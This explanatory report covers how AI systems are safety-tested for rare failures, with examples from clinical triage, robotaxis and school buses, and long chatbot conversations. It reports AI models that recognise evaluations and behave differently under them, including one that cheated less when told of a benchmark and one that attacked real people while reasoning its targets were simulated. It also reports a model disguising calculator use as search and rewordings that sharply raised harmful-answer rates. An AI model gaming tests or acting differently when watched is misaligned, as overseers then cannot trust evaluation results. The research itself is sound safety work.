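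Part of the gap between the two commercial models comes from the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If blocked prompts never lead to runaway answers, the probability of a runaway answer among the prompts that got through is about 0.12%, and the gap with GPT-5.4 shrinks from about 39-fold to 11-fold. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

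Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. In all four cases, its average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Subset simulation has to reach a failure to estimate its probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, uses the worst cases already seen to forecast worse ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use it to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than its developers can test.

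A query can be dangerous even if the model's one answer to it was fine. Each query has a failure probability, which is the share of answers that would be failures if the model answered it many times. If a thousand queries each get one acceptable answer, a pass/fail test scores them all the same, even though one may have a failure probability of 1% and another 0.0001%.

Jones and colleagues convert each query's failure probability *p* into a score:

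s = -log(-log p)

The score rises with *p*. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which high scores become rarer along a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed:

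s = -(log n + b) ÷ a

(The published formula has the wrong sign before *b*.) They then convert this score back into a probability.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The highest failure probability is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%, so about one query in 1,000 reaches 1% and one in 100 reaches 0.1%. For simplicity, draw the line through those two points. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies log p by two thirds:

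| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

The model doesn't get worse as the number of queries grows. With more queries, users are simply more likely to send a bad one.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and used it to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that the model being tested would give one specific harmful answer.

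The forecasts were compared with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so hundreds of ordinary queries help determine its forecast for the worst one. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

| What they forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
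| How often a query exceeds a chosen failure probability (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of these large misses.

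The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method based on the ten highest scores underestimated the worst query's failure probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would have a failure probability above 50%. The failure probabilities were generally larger than those in the main experiment, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

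None of these forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, because the line on a logarithmic graph would only need to extend a little further. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they checked.

### Different questions about the same model

Whether a model fails depends on the query and on chance, because the same query can get different answers. Researchers have to decide which of these to vary, and their choice determines what the estimated probability of failure means.

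Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study how a model's answers to the same query vary. They gave models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

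Drawing enough samples to measure a rare failure takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a copy of the model altered to fail more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester couldn't use it on a closed commercial model.

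An estimated failure probability applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request in 25 ways. The most effective rewording of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%, without changing the request's meaning. A tester who measured only the original wording would have called the model safe on that request.

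Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also fix the query, but they sample only from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. Each group gets about the same number of continuations, so a small group that may be heading for a failure gets more than its proportional share. To correct for this, they divide each group's original probability among its continuations. Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look harmless and 10 look worrying. Each group gets 500 continuations, but those in the worrying group together still count for only 1% of the total.

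The estimate is right on average no matter how the researchers sort the answers, but good sorting makes it more precise. With a small story-writing model, sorting by the model's internal representations at first and by a harmfulness score later was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by the score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. Even one of the best versions gave estimates of (1.29 ± 2.00) × 10^-5, so the spread between runs was larger than the estimate.

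Sampling the original model has an advantage when someone later changes the definition of failure. After Liu and colleagues widened the definition, their old samples still gave estimates within about 14% of the reference figure. Samples from methods that target one kind of failure gave estimates up to 61% too low, because those methods had rarely sampled the answers that now counted as failures.

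Kim and colleagues instead vary the question, filling a fixed template for a mathematics problem with different names and numbers and treating every combination as equally likely. Each template has about 100,000 versions. They have the model answer each version several times and score only its most common answer, which removes most chance errors and leaves the consistent ones. These consistent errors are concentrated in certain versions. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from questions containing the fraction 2/7.

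A program that learns to sample those questions more often can estimate the failure rate with fewer runs. The largest reduction in runs was a factor of 156, for one model on one template with 16 answers per question. With four answers per question, the same model and template showed almost no reduction, and most of the other reductions were below a factor of 10. The "five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% accuracy, or ten failures in a million, but the researchers compared higher failure rates, such as 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for another model on the same template.

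| | Held fixed | Varied | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | One query | The answer | The model's weights |
| Liu and colleagues | One query | The answer | The model's internal representations |
| Kim and colleagues | A question template | Names and numbers | Answers, and the correct results |
| Eshra and colleagues | The formula that generates prompts | The prompt | Answers |
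| Jones and colleagues | The source of the queries | The query | Probabilities of outputs, or many sampled answers |

These probabilities are not interchangeable. Testers can't use a low failure rate across arithmetic questions to estimate how often the model will answer one dangerous request, or use a low rate for that request to predict what users will ask.

### From a small test to a forecast

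Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries, sees no failures, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and forecasts the risk over ten million queries. The forecast relies on four premises:

1. The test queries come from the same distribution as the queries that users will send.
2. The ten worst test queries are already in the tail, where the straight line holds.
3. Users' queries are independent of one another.
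4. The grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer is a failure, is accurate.

The forecast assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. But users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and some deliberately look for wording that makes it fail. Jones and colleagues tested neither situation. They generated all the queries for each substance with the same prompt to the same language model, so their test and forecast queries were far more alike than queries from a trial and a public release would be. Angell and colleagues' test on unseen queries was easy for a similar reason. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, so nearly every unseen request was a rewording of one already in the test set. Developers can use recent real queries and update the forecast as new ones arrive, as Jones and colleagues recommend, but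 they would have to redo the calculation for a new population.

The forecast assumes that the test has already reached the tail, but the ten highest scores may all belong to an ordinary kind of bad query, while a worse kind is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, and the other scores may contain no sign that they exist. In the earlier example, the forecast failure probability for the worst of 100,000 queries was 13%. With this rarer kind, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 100,000 has a failure probability of 90%. Larger tests help, and Jones and colleagues' errors shrank as they used more queries. A developer can also fit the line to part of the data and see whether it predicts the rest, but this doesn't check the line beyond the range of the data.

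If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 - (1 - 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. But if someone posts a prompt that causes a failure and others copy it, failures will come in clusters. If they always come 100 at a time and still average one per million queries, about 99% of sets of a million queries will contain no failures and about 1% will contain a hundred. Assuming independence would then overstate the chance of at least one failure and greatly understate the chance of a hundred. Copying can also raise the average failure rate, because it changes which queries people send.

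Estimating the rate of a rare failure requires an accurate grader, because even a very good one can produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. For example, if one answer in a million is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000, it will flag about 100 acceptable answers per million, and the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. A grader that misses failures makes the estimate too low. Jones and colleagues' main experiment looked for one specific harmful answer, so it could miss the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the grader and warn that a capable model could produce harmful answers that the grader doesn't recognise.

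Two of these projects largely avoid the problem, because a program can grade the answers by counting tokens or checking a sum. Harmful advice is harder to grade. People can read the few answers that a grader flags and remove the false alarms, but to find the failures it missed, they would have to search the hundreds of thousands of answers that passed.

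## What counts as a safety failure at an extreme

A grader can't count failures until someone has defined what a failure is. This is often hard with extreme inputs, because the best response may be to refuse the task.

Suppose a nurse measures a temperature of 39.5 °C but types 395. The hypothetical triage tool should decline to sort the patient and call for help, because the reading is above its 43 °C limit. Instead, its software treats the reading as missing, fills in an average of 37.0 °C, and puts the patient in the "can wait" queue, with nothing on the nurse's screen to show the error.

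### From a defect to a safety failure

The code that fills in the average is a *defect*, a flaw that may go unnoticed for years. The *failure* occurs when somebody types 395 and the tool picks a queue. This creates a *hazard*, a situation that could lead to harm, by leaving a feverish patient in the waiting room without anyone knowing that the case is urgent. The failure is also a *safety failure* because it creates a risk of harm, even if the nurse notices the mistake in time.

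The 2021 guidance from ForHumanity separates defects from failures less clearly. It defines a defect as an error or deficiency in a system's outcomes, including inconsistent predictions for similar inputs, and a failure as an event in which the system doesn't perform as designed, including an incorrect prediction. Choosing the wrong queue fits both definitions. Keeping "defect" for the underlying flaw is more useful to testers, who need to know when fifty failures come from one flaw.

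The words "as designed" are also a problem, because a tool whose developers chose to fill in averages works as designed, but the patient is no safer. Conversely, a tool that correctly declines but records the event in the wrong colour has failed without endangering anyone. Testers therefore need to record safety failures separately from other failures.

If the nurse had typed 365 for a healthy patient at 36.5 °C, the average would have led to the right queue, but choosing any queue for a reading outside the limits is still a safety failure. A crash would have been better than a plausible answer because the nurse would have checked the thermometer again.

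ForHumanity calls a failure "material" if the potential harm is high for any one person, or moderate for a group. Because the harm only has to be potential, a test on made-up patients can reveal a material failure.

### What each acceptable response costs

A system can respond acceptably to an extreme input in several ways, and none is free.

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | The tool puts a patient at 31 °C in "see at once" | The developer needs evidence that the tool is right about such patients |
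| Declining | The tool shows no queue for a reading of 395 | The patient has no priority until somebody notices |
| Handing over to a person | The tool calls a nurse and shows the suspect reading | The nurse's time, and a longer wait for others |
| A safe stop | The tool shuts down and the hospital goes back to paper | Patients whom the tool would have handled well lose it too |

Handing a patient over to a human works only if someone can take over. ForHumanity expects a system's human overseer to know the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and be trained in when to override it. The overseer also needs time. Suppose the triage tool hands over 2% of 300 patients a day, or 6 patients. In a cold snap, many patients arrive with cold fingers, which makes the oxygen clips unreliable. The share rises to 15%, so the nurses have 45 patients to assess on a day when they are already busy.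 A tester who checks one patient at a time and counts every handover as a pass will miss this increase in workload.

ForHumanity defines robustness as maintaining regular function under extreme conditions, including conditions beyond the expected operating environment. This definition makes more sense when applied to the hospital's triage as a whole, which has to continue whether the tool or a nurse does it. Applied literally to the tool alone, it would make the tool not robust for declining cases outside its limits.

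A safe stop can also endanger people the designers didn't consider. Suppose a driverless car's main sensor fails in a narrow street. The car brakes, switches on its hazard lights and waits for help, but an ambulance comes up behind it and can't get past. The stop reduced the risk of a collision but created a risk for the patient in the ambulance, so it counts as a safety failure even though the car performed as designed.

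Stopping at once may have been the best choice available, because with a broken sensor the car might have killed someone if it had kept driving. But there were ways to avoid blocking the road for twenty minutes, such as having the car creep to the kerb at walking pace or letting a paramedic move it. The test should therefore continue after the car has stopped and measure how long the road stays blocked, because a simulation that ends when the speed reaches zero would record a success.

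### Three pass rules

Once testers have counted the safety failures, somebody has to decide how many are too many. Here are invented results for 1,000 extreme patients, each of whom both the tool and a group of experienced nurses assessed:

| | Tool | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients placed in too urgent a queue | 30 | 12 |
| Patients in danger placed in "can wait" | 2 | 5 |

The tool fails under a rule that allows no failures, and the nurses would too. The rule also gives developers a reason to test less, because a tool that rarely fails will usually pass a small test. The rule does suit the code that checks the operating limits, because the right response to 395 is always clear, and if the code gets it wrong once, it will get it wrong every time.

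A *severity-weighted limit* gives each mistake a number of points and sets a maximum total. Let a needlessly urgent queue cost 1 point, a dangerous wait cost *w* points, and the limit be 60. The tool's total is

30 + 2w

With w = 10 the tool scores 50 and passes, and with w = 20 it scores 70 and fails. The test results don't determine which weight is right. A weighted total also lets a developer offset a dangerous mistake by removing enough trivial ones. ForHumanity's definition of "material" avoids this trade-off because high potential harm to one person is enough by itself to qualify, but it doesn't give a numerical threshold for "high".

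Under the third rule, the tool passes if it is no worse than a competent human. The nurses made fewer mistakes overall than the tool, but five of theirs were dangerous, compared with two of the tool's. On the same points system, the nurses score 12 + 5*w*, so the tool does better whenever *w* is above 6. Many clinicians would probably accept that a dangerous wait is more than six times as bad as a needlessly urgent queue, and they wouldn't have to agree on an exact weight. But the difference in dangerous mistakes is weak evidence, because if the tool and the nurses were equally likely to make each of the seven, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time.

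A fair comparison between the tool and nurses covers every patient, including those the tool hands over, because leaving them out can make the tool look safer than it is. Suppose that out of 100 very cold patients, the tool handles 60 clear cases and gets 3 wrong, then hands the other 40 to nurses, who get 8 wrong. Working alone, the nurses would have got 2 of the clear cases and 8 of the hard ones wrong. The tool's error rate on the cases it keeps is 5% and the nurses' rate on all 100 is 10%, but the hospital makes 11 mistakes with the tool and 10 without it.

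A tool that performs as well as a person isn't always safe enough. If nurses and the tool both miss 40% of cases of a rare condition, the tool meets the standard of human performance, but patients are still in danger. ForHumanity tells organisations to look for an industry standard, or borrow one from a related field if none exists, and to record the lack of a standard as a remaining risk.

### Long conversations and people in crisis

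A chatbot has no numerical limits like the triage tool's, but a conversation can be extremely long, the person typing can be in extreme distress, or both. In August 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a person who mentions suicide. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

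A model fails if a longer conversation history makes its reply to an alarming message less safe. Testers can check for this with a metamorphic relation, placing the same message after 5 earlier messages and after 500 and checking that the reply after 500 is no less safe. The wording may change, since the longer history contains more information about the person. A test that sends one alarming message to a fresh chat can't find this failure.

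Crisis conversations are a small share of use, but a large provider handles them routinely. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

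OpenAI says an update it worked on with more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many such replies remain. If 10% of replies fell short before the update, 2% to 3.5% still would.

In 2026, OpenAI reported further gains from giving GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, short summaries of safety-related context. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy is worth testing separately because a mistake in a summary could affect later replies. OpenAI still describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, and has introduced tests that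 simulate extended conversations about mental health.

The acceptable responses change when the user is in crisis. A model should decline when given a temperature of 395, but refusing to talk to a suicidal person may be a safety failure. OpenAI's models can encourage the person to contact a helpline or emergency services, and OpenAI's added Trusted Contact feature can notify someone close to the user and explain how to help.

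Notifying another person can also do harm. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flag 0.5% of everyone else. With 100,000 users, 150 of them in crisis, it would send 135 justified notifications and about 499 mistaken ones. Some users would then stop confiding in the chatbot, which a test of single conversations would not show either.

### Long task runs

An AI agent can also fail because a task is long. An agent that handles each decision safely 99.9% of the time would look excellent in a short test, but if its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without an unsafe one.

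An agent's mistakes in a long run may not be independent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A long run gives tools more chances to fail. Testers can deliberately break a tool at step 5 and again at step 500, then check whether the agent reports the problem, stops, or looks for an unauthorised workaround.

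### Does an extreme test predict behaviour in use?

Developers often argue that because a model behaved safely in an extreme test scenario, it will behave safely when something similar happens to a user. This follows only if the scenario could arise, the model treated it as real, and the testers measured the harm they care about.

A scenario that could arise, or even one that has, may be a poor guide to how often a model will fail. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases where the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about as often as chance would. These prompts can show whether a known weakness remains, but they come from an unusual subset of what people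 ask.

There is now a lot of evidence that models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real use or tests. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

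A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic has tried to distinguish the two by examining the model's internal states, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The evidence linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

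Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that the direction can vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, and peralice chose the wording that had looked most telling in earlier work, so other wordings may have less effect.

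Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that tests can also make models look worse than they are. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real use, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated objective was correct. This may explain peralice's result, because the added sentence announced a test and also hinted at what it measured.

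A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This is good advice for detecting a problem, but Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume that a model will fail as often in use as it does in a test.

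Even a model that takes the scenario seriously can pass with an unsafe reply if the grader checks for the wrong thing. For example, if the grader only checks whether a reply to a suicidal user mentions a hotline, a reply that gives the number and then adds dangerous advice will pass. Expert ratings of whole replies are better, but they still don't measure what happened to the person.

### Replaying real conversations

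OpenAI has tried to avoid artificial scenarios with *deployment simulation*, a method described in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how often known kinds occur. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results.

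This largely removes the cues that reveal a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts were fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

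The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but developers don't know before release which rates those will be. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce.

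The graders produce both the forecast and the figure that researchers later check it against. If the graders overlook some kind of harm, it will be missing from both, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The new model writes only the last reply, so in a conversation of 200 messages, every earlier reply comes from the old model. If the new model's safeguards weaken as its own replies accumulate, the test might not show it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies didn't meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates, but those estimates are averages over all traffic, so a problem confined to the longest conversations would barely change them.

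For agents, the researchers also have to simulate the tools, since an untested model with access to live systems could do real damage. They used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees and simulated the tools with a second language model, which had access to the original code and past tool responses, among other aids. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulation was run without those aids.

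The method's main limit is that it can miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and detecting an entirely new kind of misbehaviour required a higher rate, about one in 33,000. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests and red teams for such cases.

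Tests of crisis conversations can quickly reach that limit. If one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts and the model replies harmfully to 1% of those, then one in 200,000 of all messages gets a harmful reply, which is right at the edge of what the simulation can measure.

Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer failures with a method much like importance sampling. At the same 1% rate, a separate sample of 100,000 crisis messages would turn up about 1,000 harmful replies. The sample would still omit Temporary Chats, which OpenAI excluded from the study and which a person who wants to talk about suicide might well choose.

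## Turning adverse events into tests

A failure too rare to appear in a million simulated conversations may still happen when many more people use the system. If someone reports it, testers can build new tests from the report. They first need to know whether the report describes harm, a system failure, or both, because a report of harm doesn't prove that the system failed, and even a serious failure may hurt no one.

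### Harm, failure and near miss

In drug trials, an "adverse event" is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who received the treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. If a volunteer on a new heart drug breaks an ankle, the doctors record it. One broken ankle means little, but if 30 volunteers on the drug fall and only 5 in an equally large placebo group do, the drug may be making people dizzy. Nobody would notice the pattern if each doctor reported only the injuries that looked drug-related.

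For AI, an adverse event is harm that occurred while a system was in use, whether or not anyone has shown that the system caused it. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have harmed someone but didn't. An *incident* is either of these. Whether something counts as a failure depends only on what the system did.

| Event | Failure? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026 | Yes | No |
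| The invented triage tool correctly chooses "see at once", but the patient dies despite prompt treatment | No | Yes |
| A robotaxi hits a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 | Under investigation | Yes |

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car in the Santa Monica case was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The car may have been going too fast for a street near a school, or perhaps no driver could have stopped in time. Testers can use the case before anyone settles this, because they should test how a car responds to a child stepping into the road near a school.

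A letter from the Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) describes a near miss in which a robotaxi drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

### From a report to a regression test

Suppose a 52-year-old woman arrives at the invented hospital with a temperature of 33.8 °C and an oxygen reading of 96%. The triage tool puts her in the "can wait" queue, and she collapses 90 minutes later. Turning this event into tests takes six steps.

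1. *Collect.* A nurse files a report, the woman's husband complains, and a monthly review of collapses in the waiting room finds the case again. The hospital should also collect near misses, such as every patient whom a nurse moved to a more urgent queue.
2. *Remove duplicates.* The three reports describe one event. Counting them separately would make dramatic cases look more common than they are. Testers should still keep all three, because each may contain details that the others lack.
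3. *Reconstruct the inputs.* Testers need the values that the tool received, which may differ from those on the patient's chart. If the temperature never reached the tool and the software filled in 37.0 °C, the problem isn't how the tool treats cold patients. Testers then replay the case on the software version that was running that day. If it picks a different queue, the reconstruction is missing something.
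4. *Vary the inputs toward their extremes.* The log shows that the tool did receive 33.8 °C. Testers lower the temperature in tenths of a degree to the tool's limit of 30.0 °C, then to 29.9 °C, and lower the oxygen reading as well.
5. *Decide the right behavior.* A panel of doctors sees the woman's readings but not what happened to her, because people who know that a patient collapsed tend to think the danger was obvious. The panel chooses "see at once". If it also agrees that being colder or having less oxygen never makes such a patient less urgent, that judgment covers every combination of 39 temperatures and 37 oxygen readings, or 1,443 cases. At 29.9 °C the tool should decline and call the nurse.
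6. *Add the cases to the regression tests.* The original case should fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. Testers run it again on later versions. They also hide some of the variations from the developers, who might otherwise repair the tool only for the cases they have seen.

A failure can't be reconstructed if nobody kept the inputs. ForHumanity's 2021 guidance recommends, but doesn't require, a recorder for autonomous systems that stores enough about sensors, conditions and human actions to revisit a failure.

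### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released new driving software on August 20, 2025, and deployed it widely in mid-September. On September 22, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a software fault, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

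Waymo found that first case through its own monitoring, but the public investigation started with a video from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation on October 17, cites media reports as the reason. In Austin, bus drivers had not told the school district about any Waymo cars. District staff found the violations by reviewing bus camera footage after learning of the Atlanta case, as Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* explains. A district without cameras on its buses might not have found any violations.

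#### The fault and the fix

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. The rule about priority vehicles predated the release and had not caused this behavior until then. A regression test with a stopped bus might have caught the problem before release, but only if the simulated bus triggered the same wrong prediction.

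Waymo updated its cars between November 5 and November 17 to prioritize waiting for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. On November 20, the Austin school district wrote that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars may not have had it yet.

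Four days later, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

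#### What happened afterwards

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

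The January 12 violation had a different cause from the recalled fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The November update, as Waymo described it, changed how the software ranked two of its own rules, so it would not have corrected a wrong answer from a person. A parking-lot test would reveal this problem only if someone deliberately gave the car a wrong answer.

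There may be other causes too. The district's count goes back to the first week of classes in August, before Waymo's first known case. The transport director said some cars didn't stop at all, while the recall describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved on.

The NTSB added another violation, from March 25, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

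#### Did the fix help?

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards may be several times as long. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after.

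Austin's school district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week up to November 20, then counted five more in the eight weeks to mid-January. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the later rate was about one per school week. The drop could be due to chance, since an unchanged rate of 1.5 would produce five or fewer violations in five school weeks about a quarter of the time.

Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and buses make fewer trips in the summer. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the citation rate only if someone knows how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

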